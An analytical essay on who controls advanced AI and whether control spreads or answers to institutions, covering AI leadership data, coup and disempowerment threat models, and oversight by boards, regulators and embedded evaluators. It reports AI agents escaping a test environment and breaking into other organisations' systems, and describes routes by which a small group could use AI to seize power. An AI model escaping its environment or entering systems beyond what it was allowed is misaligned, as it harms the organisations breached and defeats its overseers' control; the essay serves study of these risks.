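Stories about daily life have their own reason to leave out the controllers. Most patients today could not say whose computers hold their medical records, so a story told only from a patient's point of view would be less realistic if she knew who owned her AI doctor. But ownership sometimes affects daily life. Her doctor could stop answering for an afternoon because two companies were in dispute, or ask her to accept new terms before discussing her test results. An author can show such an incident without explaining the whole industry.

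Some people are also penalised for speaking. In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) asks what we may infer when someone does not object to a claim that they should consider false. She argues that the usual account treats conversation as more cooperative than it is and leaves out people whom society has systematically marginalised. She writes about objections rather than stories, but a similar caution applies here. A young researcher who hopes to work for an AI company may have strong views about who should own it and good reasons not to publish them.

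Finally, an author can leave control out on purpose and say so, as Aguirre did when he explained the contest's fixed balance of power. Readers then cannot treat the omission as evidence that the author overlooked control, but the explanation does not show that the depiction would still work if control were included.

### Leaving something out and assuming something false

In the late 1980s, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished abstraction, which means leaving out some of what is true, from idealisation, which means assuming something false, usually something flattering. Her distinction makes it possible to examine a depiction without guessing at its author's thoughts. A bus timetable that omits the drivers' names is an abstraction, and one that assumes there is never any traffic is an idealisation. O'Neill thought that all reasoning needs abstraction. She objected to theorists who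 claimed only to abstract but described people as more rational and independent than anyone is.

The distinction needs a small change for depictions of the future, because claims about 2045 aren't true or false in the way that claims about today's traffic are. Such a depiction can count as idealised if it relies on something that is untrue today and gives no reason to expect it to become true.

A reader can test whether a depiction is idealised by imagining different owners for the AI and checking whether the story still works. In the invented story at the beginning, an AI doctor serves everyone on earth, free and at any hour. If a company with impatient shareholders owned the doctor, the company might start charging. If a government owned it, the government might cut off citizens of a hostile country. The story works only if the owner is generous or can be made to act generously, so by leaving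 the owner out, the author has assumed one or the other.

Another story might describe a man who uses an AI to translate his grandmother's letters after her funeral. The story would make sense with almost any owner of the AI, as long as the translator worked that afternoon. This author also leaves out who controls the AI, but the story doesn't depend on it, so the omission is only an abstraction.

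By this test, a depiction can have a serious fault even if its author is blameless. Bostrom or a contest team might have thought about control for years and still have written something that works only under a kind owner, while a careless author might have written a story that works under any owner. The test has limits, because people can disagree about what a company or government would do, and a determined reader could find a hidden assumption in almost any depiction.

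The philosopher Charles Mills used O'Neill's distinction in *Ideal Theory as Ideology* (2005) to criticise "ideal theory", political philosophy that starts by describing a perfectly just society. Mills accepted that every theory has to leave things out, but he objected that ideal theorists idealised people and institutions so much that actual injustice hardly appeared. He listed silence about oppression among the usual features of their work. He thought this suited people whom the existing order had treated well, who were much more common among philosophers than in the general population.

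Mills was writing mainly about race, gender and class, so applying his argument to the ownership of data centres extends it. The argument does fit some hopeful depictions. Anyone who describes a fair world without mentioning who owns most of the compute today has skipped the part that today's owners would find most uncomfortable. The omission benefits those owners, but that does not prove the author intended it to.

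John Rawls, one of Mills's main targets, had argued that people need an idea of a just society before they can deal systematically with injustice, because otherwise they do not know what their reforms are for. A. John Simmons later defended this view on the grounds that a change can be an improvement in itself and still lead away from the final goal. For example, giving every government a copy of the best AI model might spread power now but make a joint international project impossible later. Whether that would be a mistake depends on which future one wants. Amartya Sen replied to such arguments that people can compare two smaller mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Similarly, it may be obvious, even without a picture of a perfect world, that a regulator who can suspend an AI model is better than one who cannot.

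Rawls's defence supports writing hopeful depictions, but it is a poor reason to leave the controllers out of them. His ideal society has a constitution and basic institutions that distribute rights and powers, and he idealised it mainly by assuming that people would comply with its rules. An author who followed his example would describe who controls AI and what they are allowed to do, then assume they follow those rules.

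### A survey of positive visions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows more broadly what hopeful authors leave open. Its author defends positive visions much as Rawls defended ideal theory, arguing that people can reason backwards from a good outcome to the institutions that might produce it. The author also says that the survey excludes concrete worldbuilding and concentrates on values and incentives, so any reader can see what has been left out.

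The survey's author contrasts the visions in the post with a "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, which the author attributes to most leaders of frontier AI companies and most public discussion. In this picture, AI fixes the obvious problems and leaves everything else much as it was. The survey's author doubts that such a world would be stable, because somebody would push the technology further. People would also still compete for things such as status, which abundance cannot multiply, and would still need to settle questions of governance and power.

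The more developed visions fall into five overlapping groups, and most of them run into the question of control somewhere:

- In "liberal pluralist" futures, communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave. Something must be strong enough to protect that right against very powerful groups, and nobody can leave the authority that does so.
- In "waypoint" futures, humanity puts off permanent decisions until it understands more. Someone has to decide when it has thought for long enough.
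- In "cosmic bargains", AIs let humanity keep a limited part of the universe. It is unclear why they would keep their word.
- In "preference extrapolation", AIs work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Whoever designs the process has enormous influence, even if it later refers most decisions back to humanity.
- In the remaining group, abundance makes cooperation more attractive than conflict, and AI makes it easier for people to find and enforce good bargains.

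The survey discusses these problems openly, so they are not evidence that everyone who imagines such futures has ignored them. It is also one person's reading of a selection of works. It does not count how many of the works name the controllers, and it acknowledges that almost all of them come from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalist writing and analytic philosophy. A survey of Nigerian novels or Catholic social thought might produce quite different groups.

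Hopeful people may disagree about control partly because they fear different things. Those who mainly fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI tend to accept more concentrated power, because fewer people would then have access to dangerous systems. Others mainly fear that one group will impose its values forever, so they want power to stay spread out, even if that means some disorder. Two authors who don't say who controls AI may therefore be imagining opposite arrangements.

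The visions based on abundance depend most plainly on who controls advanced AI. They work only if power remains distributed enough among AI systems and people that nobody can impose an outcome alone. The survey's author lists this distribution of power as a precondition of cooperation, so abundance cannot be its source. Most visions also barely cover the period before abundance arrives, when AI is improving quickly, the means of cooperating are unfinished and, in the author's words, "power is up for grabs".

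## Will control of advanced AI spread out by itself?

A writer who puts an AI doctor in every village may leave out who controls the doctors because she expects so many people to share control that none of them matters much. In her view, control spreads without a law or treaty because companies compete, prices fall, and anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, much as computers spread from a few governments and large companies to almost everyone. The happy ending of CFG's "Plateau" scenario, in which small models run on phones and AI feels "truly democratised", seems to rely on a similar process.

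### Rivals, copies and falling prices

Good evidence supports the assumption. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for 100 days. Epoch AI calculated this from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 tests. Seventeen models held first place between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks.

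These figures count models rather than companies, so they exaggerate how often the lead passes from one company to another. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1, and the two models together led for 194 days. OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest leads, and Anthropic made the other. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the rise is within the margin of error.

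Still, the leader is not the best at everything, and its rivals have stayed close. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost disappeared.

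Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it matters how far these models trail closed ones. Epoch AI compared the best of each for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that the open models were four months behind on average. From 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months. Epoch AI's method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

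The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading closed developers also do not always release their best models. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

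Even seven months is a short time. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis argues in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue rise sharply. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models within a year.

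The price of running AI models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Better methods contributed most, cutting the price by a factor of about three each year, and competition and cheaper hardware also contributed.

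Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives about the same rate, using the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model. If this costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that, assuming the fastest plausible fall in prices. Epoch AI warns that prices may fall more slowly in future, and that small models trained to imitate large ones are often more brittle than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that estimate didn't account for reasoning models, which write far more text before they answer.

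If these trends last, the world may have many AI systems of similar ability with many owners. A company a few months ahead would have little time to turn its lead into permanent dominance, because customers could switch and rivals could learn from its products. People would also have more chances to correct mistakes. If one AI turned out to have bad goals, the others could help contain it, provided attack was not much easier than defence.

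### What a downloaded model needs

Falling prices do not close the gap between a town that can run one copy of a model and a company that can run a million. If the price falls tenfold, the town can run ten copies and the company ten million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The extra capacity went to whoever had the chips, and Epoch AI attributes about 71% of the world's AI compute to five companies.

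However, no single developer dominates the use of compute. Even OpenAI, probably the largest user among developers at the end of 2025, had only 10% to 15% of the world's supply.

Whether the town needs more than ten copies depends on what it wants them for. A patient with chest pain needs a correct diagnosis, which is still correct if somebody else has a better model. But the result of a lawsuit, an election or a war depends partly on what AI the other side has.

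The computer scientist Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, explains this with game theory. Textbook game theory assumes that both players know every possible move and can think for as long as they like. But a much more intelligent player could predict the other's strategy and use moves the other did not know existed. If intelligence grows with compute, the player with more chips has this advantage even when both sides' models have the same weights.

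A hopeful story about medicine could therefore come true even if only the models spread, but a story in which ordinary citizens can still defeat a government or a company in court may also need the compute to spread.

The supply of open models also depends on a few companies' willingness to release them. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's stronger Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as available only through an API. If the releases stopped, everyone who relied on them would have to train their own models or keep using old ones that fell further behind.

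### The cost of keeping up

Running AI at a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but running the most capable models gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On one set of difficult science questions, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending. In November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

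So a small organisation can afford AI that was remarkable a year or two ago, but only a rich one can make heavy use of today's best systems.

Developing such a model costs far more than running it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Its total computing power had already grown about seventeenfold in two years.

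Everyone else has to keep buying more computing power to maintain their share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a university bought the same amount every year, its share of new purchases would fall to about a hundredth of its original level after five years.

Chips can leak to people who are not supposed to have them, but not as easily as weights. Trade data from 2024 and 2025 suggest that smugglers moved more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. That is less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026.

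Some newcomers can still enter despite the scale of investment. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers while owning very little hardware, because investors gave them the money to rent it. Another company could do the same, but it would probably have to rent from the same few owners, some of which sell competing models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Investment can give a company a lead, and AI that does AI research might make the lead grow. The company with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and find better ways to train the next one. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The company can also use each model internally for months before anyone else sees it.

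OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI. Their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. This growth can't continue for long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply their use by about 4,000.

A small calculation shows what a lasting difference in speed would do. Suppose two companies start with capabilities *a* and *b*, and multiply them each year by *g* and *h*. After *t* years,

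first company's capability ÷ second company's capability = (a/b) × (g/h)^t

If the companies start out equally capable and grow by factors of 3 and 2.5 a year, the ratio between their capabilities increases by 20% a year. After ten years, the first company is about 6.2 times as capable as the second and has about 86% of their combined capability. The second company is by then more than 9,000 times as capable as when it started, so it has not failed in any ordinary sense.

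The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|
| Equal starts, growth factors of 3 and 2.5 | 86% |
| Leader starts twice as capable, equal growth | 67% |
| Equal starts, growth factors of 3 and 2.5, but nine rivals instead of one | 41% |
| Equal starts, and the leader's 20% yearly advantage halves every year | 59% |
| Leader grows by a factor of 3, and one rival matches it four months later | 59% |

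Adding capabilities together makes sense only if capability is measured by something like the number of equally good AI workers a company can run. Adding scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be meaningless, because a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80.

Diminishing returns could shrink the leader's advantage. AI researchers might make the easy discoveries first and need much more effort for each later one. They might also have to wait for training runs to finish and for builders to connect new power stations. If one round of improvement took three months, a rival four months behind would be little more than one round behind, and the leader would have only a small advantage in trying to take over the world.

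Diffusion, the spread of ideas from one developer to another, would change the model more deeply. A rival that can train on the leader's answers, hire its engineers or read its papers stays some time behind the leader instead of growing at an independent rate. The record of open models fits this pattern better than a widening gap, since their average lag grew only from three months to four while AI improved enormously.

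But the same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the leader's capability triples every year, a four-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If its capability grows a hundredfold every year, the same lead makes it about 4.6 times as capable, which gives it 82% of the pair's combined capability.

Diffusion also depends partly on what the leading company releases. A company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals less to copy. Outsiders might not notice its lead growing, because Epoch AI can only measure models with enough results on public tests.

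### Rulers who need fewer people

Competition among AI companies may not protect anyone outside them. A president who wants to cancel an election today needs soldiers to guard the closed polling stations and officials to carry out his orders. Governments also need people to work and pay taxes, and employers need staff who do not go on strike. If AI and robots could do these jobs, rulers and owners would have less reason to care whether everyone else cooperated.

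Three works from 2025 describe what might follow. In the first, someone deliberately seizes power. In the second, the people at the top keep the power they have and stop investing in everyone else. In the third, nobody plans the outcome, and even the people at the top may lose control.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than any human at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

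The main objection is that such a group would need a long lead over everyone else, and leads have recently been short. Armies also still consist mostly of people, and building robots to replace them would take years. These points make a sudden coup by the head of an AI company less likely. They are less reassuring about a president, who would only need better AI than his own parliament had, even if China's were better still. He could gain that advantage by keeping the best systems for the government and restricting everyone else's access, unless the law or the courts stopped him.

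Barak worries that even an elected government could use AI to go after its opponents. He imagines AI tax inspectors that would never leak a document, report wrongdoing or resign.

Davidson and colleagues favour training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as one of several remedies. Barak wants AI to have good character but doubts that good character can prevent a power grab, because an AI in a secret facility cannot go home, talk to its neighbours and read the news, so it may not realise what it is helping with. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to build AI that decides for itself when to leak classified information.

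Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described the second danger in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil tend to neglect their people because they do not need to tax them. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies may similarly find that schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves. Employers may stop training young people for jobs that AI will soon do. This could all happen without a coup, and perhaps without any change to the constitution.

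The main objection is Barak's argument that a permanent underclass is not tenable while democracy lasts, because a government whose policies hurt most voters would have to respond. He adds that many economists doubt AI would create such an underclass. Norway also shows that an oil-rich country can still look after its people.

However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its workers could still strike. Voters with nothing to offer except their votes would depend much more on politicians to keep counting those votes honestly. The objection is therefore persuasive mainly for countries with strong institutions.

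*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes the third danger. It argues that companies, governments and culture serve human interests partly because they cannot function without humans. As AI gradually takes over the work, that dependence disappears, and nothing else guarantees that these institutions will keep serving people.

People could lose control to AI without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to a faster company that doesn't, so its owner may let an AI make the decisions. She may then approve plans she no longer understands because rejecting them would ruin her. These changes can reinforce one another, for example if companies run by AI persuade governments to remove the laws that slow them down.

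Having many comparable AI systems offers little protection against humans losing control, and may make the problem worse. A firm without competitors could choose to keep humans in charge and accept the cost, but firms in fierce competition might be unable to afford it.

The main objection is that people with loyal and intelligent AI advisers would foresee the problem. A citizen could ask her AI which laws would preserve her influence, and millions of AIs could help their users organise. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that understanding a problem does not always enable people to solve it. Fishermen may all know that they are depleting the fish, yet each may keep fishing because the others will. But fishermen do sometimes agree on quotas, and nobody knows whether AI would ease such agreements faster than it intensified competition.

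### Spreading the danger as well

A government that disliked concentrated power could try to spread AI deliberately, for instance by requiring developers to publish their models' weights. Anthony Aguirre, who helped design the worldbuilding contest, has expressed doubts about open models as a remedy. The people with the most compute would still benefit most from them, and criminals might benefit too.

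GLM 5.3, one of the best open models, illustrates the danger. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them. A report by Ament and colleagues, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close the account of a customer who does this, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

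So far, the danger has been hard to see in everyday life. Epoch AI reports that polls of American adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short period, and such a poll could miss attacks on hospitals or companies.

If each controller of a dangerous AI has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 5% with five controllers, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. The 1% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the controllers act independently and cannot prevent each other's disasters.

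In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt the new tools sooner. AI lowers the cost of finding and fixing software faults, and a small charity could have AI working on its security day and night. He is less confident about biological weapons, where he sees limits on what models will answer mainly as a way to gain time. Society could use that time to screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster. If open models continue to lag closed ones by as much as they have recently, there might be only four to seven months to build defences such as vaccine factories before a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model is free to download.

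Barak describes a choice between control and distribution. To prevent misuse, a government might limit the best models to trusted users, keep research secret or restrict open models. To prevent a few people from gaining too much power, it might do nearly the opposite. A pause in development could also protect the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had tested weapons before it existed. He rejects both extremes but worries more about concentrated power, so he wants restrictions to be narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

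Barak disagrees with people who would reserve the most powerful models for national security and the developers' own research. He argues that these are the riskiest uses of all, and that if an AI is reliable enough for them, its developer should also be able to make it safe enough for the public. Failures are easier to miss when outside researchers and millions of users can't use the model.

Barak's argument deals better with accidents than with malice. An AI might work well for a careful government scientist and still be dangerous when used by someone who wants to start an epidemic. Barak acknowledges that a public model faces different attacks, and he relies on close monitoring to deter and catch the attackers.

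Barak also works at OpenAI, which sells this kind of public access, though he writes in a personal capacity. When he praises wide distribution, his main example is the nearly one billion people who use ChatGPT. These people can use the AI but don't control it, and monitoring them for misuse would give the company, or at least its AI, more information about them. A public that mainly fears misuse might still accept this arrangement.

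Wide access could also end quickly, leaving a few people in control of AI even though nobody set out to concentrate control. In one of Barak's scenarios, people blame AI for the loss of their jobs, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Compute becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and withholds all new models from the public, so only the laboratories and national security agencies can use the best systems. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret programme of its own.

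## Can institutions make the controllers answer for what they do?

A hopeful author can accept that a few people will control advanced AI and still assume that they will answer to an effective public authority. On that assumption, if the company behind the AI doctor began to favour one drug, the authority would notice, demand an explanation, and either punish the company or take the doctor away from it. The author may not describe this authority, since any decent society in 2045 would presumably have one, just as most societies today have food inspectors.

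AI companies can try to create such an authority by limiting their own power, and governments can try by passing laws and sending inspectors. The public could also own part of the companies, or several countries could run one project together. These arrangements make the controllers accountable in Bovens's sense only if some forum can find out what they did and impose consequences.

### Companies that limit their own power

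Anthropic lets a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors through a special class of shares. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares at first let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors, and would later let them elect two and then three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can also remove the directors they choose.

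Anthropic reports that the Trust's directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined it. By Means's test, the trustees therefore control Anthropic. Their directors can ask to see any document and can dismiss Amodei.

It is less clear who could dismiss the trustees. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so trustees who avoid asking hard questions might choose successors who do the same.

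*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The post was written before the Trust had its majority, and companies that list their shares in the United States have to publish their charters, so some of the secrecy has probably ended. Some way to overrule the trustees is sensible, in case five unelected people do something disastrous. But if stockholders could easily use it whenever safety became expensive, the Trust would protect the public only when investors didn't object. The Trust's power therefore depends heavily on how many votes an override takes and who holds them.

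OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on public officials. When the company, then controlled by a nonprofit, restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says they agreed not to in return for 20 concessions. Delaware News (2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may not consider how much money the stockholders would make. The nonprofit's safety committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

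Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original plan. Its later review (Not For Private Gain, 2026) calls the rule about stockholders' money the most important concession. The rule may also be the hardest to enforce. A director who wanted to release a model for the money could argue that a delay would help a more reckless competitor, and it would be hard to prove she had any other motive.

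The Foundation would also be a stronger forum if fewer of its directors sat on the board of the company it has to oversee. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of them did.

OpenAI's board had already tried to use its power once. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

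By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. Many of them had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors, including Sutskever, left the board.

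The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI was worth little without its staff, who could take their knowledge to a company with enough computers to use it. The Foundation could face the same threat today. Another interpretation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff almost no reasons, and a detailed account of what Altman had done might have persuaded more of them to stay. The new board hired a law firm, which found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

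By 2045, AI might do so much of the work that a company would have hardly any employees who could threaten to leave if the board fired the chief executive. The board could then replace him more easily, unless the AI systems took their orders from him.

### Laws, audits and inspectors

Some of the public checks on AI companies are laws and others are promises.

| Arrangement | Who asks the questions | What they can impose | Position in December 2026 |
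|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines and limits on access to the market | In force; the Commission is known to have asked for information |
| Illinois SB 315 | State officials, using independent audits | Civil action by the attorney general | Signed; first duties begin in January 2027, and audits in January 2028 |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty | Voluntary, with target dates |
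| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Voluntary; work has begun at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements |

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $70 billion in yearly sales, a 3% fine would be $2.1 billion, which is less than Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for one month of compute at full delivery. Losing its European customers would probably hurt the company much more than the fine.

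The Commission began to use these powers after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their outside evaluators and how they monitor their models.

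Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court rejected this argument, the inspectors would often arrive too late. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

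When Hardwareluxx reported on the inquiry, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a new difficulty for accountability, since a company can't explain what it hasn't noticed.

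Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The full reports will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public will see redacted summaries, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law applies to any major developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so a state with about 4% of the American population may obtain information that helps everyone else.

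The auditors will check whether each developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The trade group TechNet has nearly the opposite concern, that the law asks private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", as myMotherLode's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* reports. Both concerns come from the lack of an agreed standard for how safe an AI system should be. A coalition of start-ups also objected to the cost, but the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

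From January 2027, Illinois will also prohibit developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. This may matter sooner than the audits, because the attorney general will be able to sue a company that lies about a danger if somebody discovers the lie.

The White House accord is much weaker. President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*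 (2026).

In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment but no fine under the accord. The dates are still useful because journalists and voters can check whether the companies kept their promises.

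### Outsiders in the building

Embedded evaluators can learn more than most regulators because they work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers got company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports. It can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

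Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with.

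Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company because banks get whole teams of inspectors backed by decades of experience. The six people with employee-level access also have as many documents to read as an employee does. A more basic difference is that bank inspectors work for a regulator that can punish the bank.

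Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see some unreleased models, source code and training data. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their tasks are narrow and that none can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

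The terms differ by evaluator. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo needs OpenAI's approval before it seriously questions most employees. It can publish an alarming claim from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He concludes that people should welcome the work, which no law forced OpenAI to allow, but that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

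Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

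Like Bovens's ombudsmen, evaluators depend on others to act on their findings. If METR published a highly critical report about Anthropic, the trustees might replace a director, customers might leave and the European Commission might open an investigation. If none of them acted, Anthropic could carry on as before.

A court can order a company to hand over documents and require its employees to answer questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the case could take years. But the suit gives a public official a chance to test in court what evaluators can learn only if the company cooperates.

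### Shares for the public

The public could become a part-owner of AGI companies instead of regulating their owners. Nick Bostrom suggests a modest version of this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments from many countries would buy shares in them. The companies would adopt stronger governance rules, and the host government would set safety requirements and make seizure of investors' property less likely. Countries could add international agreements where useful and possible.

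Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though he says the status quo resembles it only imperfectly. He does not claim to be very confident in the model, but thinks it may be more practical than a new international organisation, especially if AGI arrives soon. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a LessWrong post, adds that the model builds on property rights, which have been tested much more than any newly designed institution. The model would also give foreign investors a reason to want the company to succeed.

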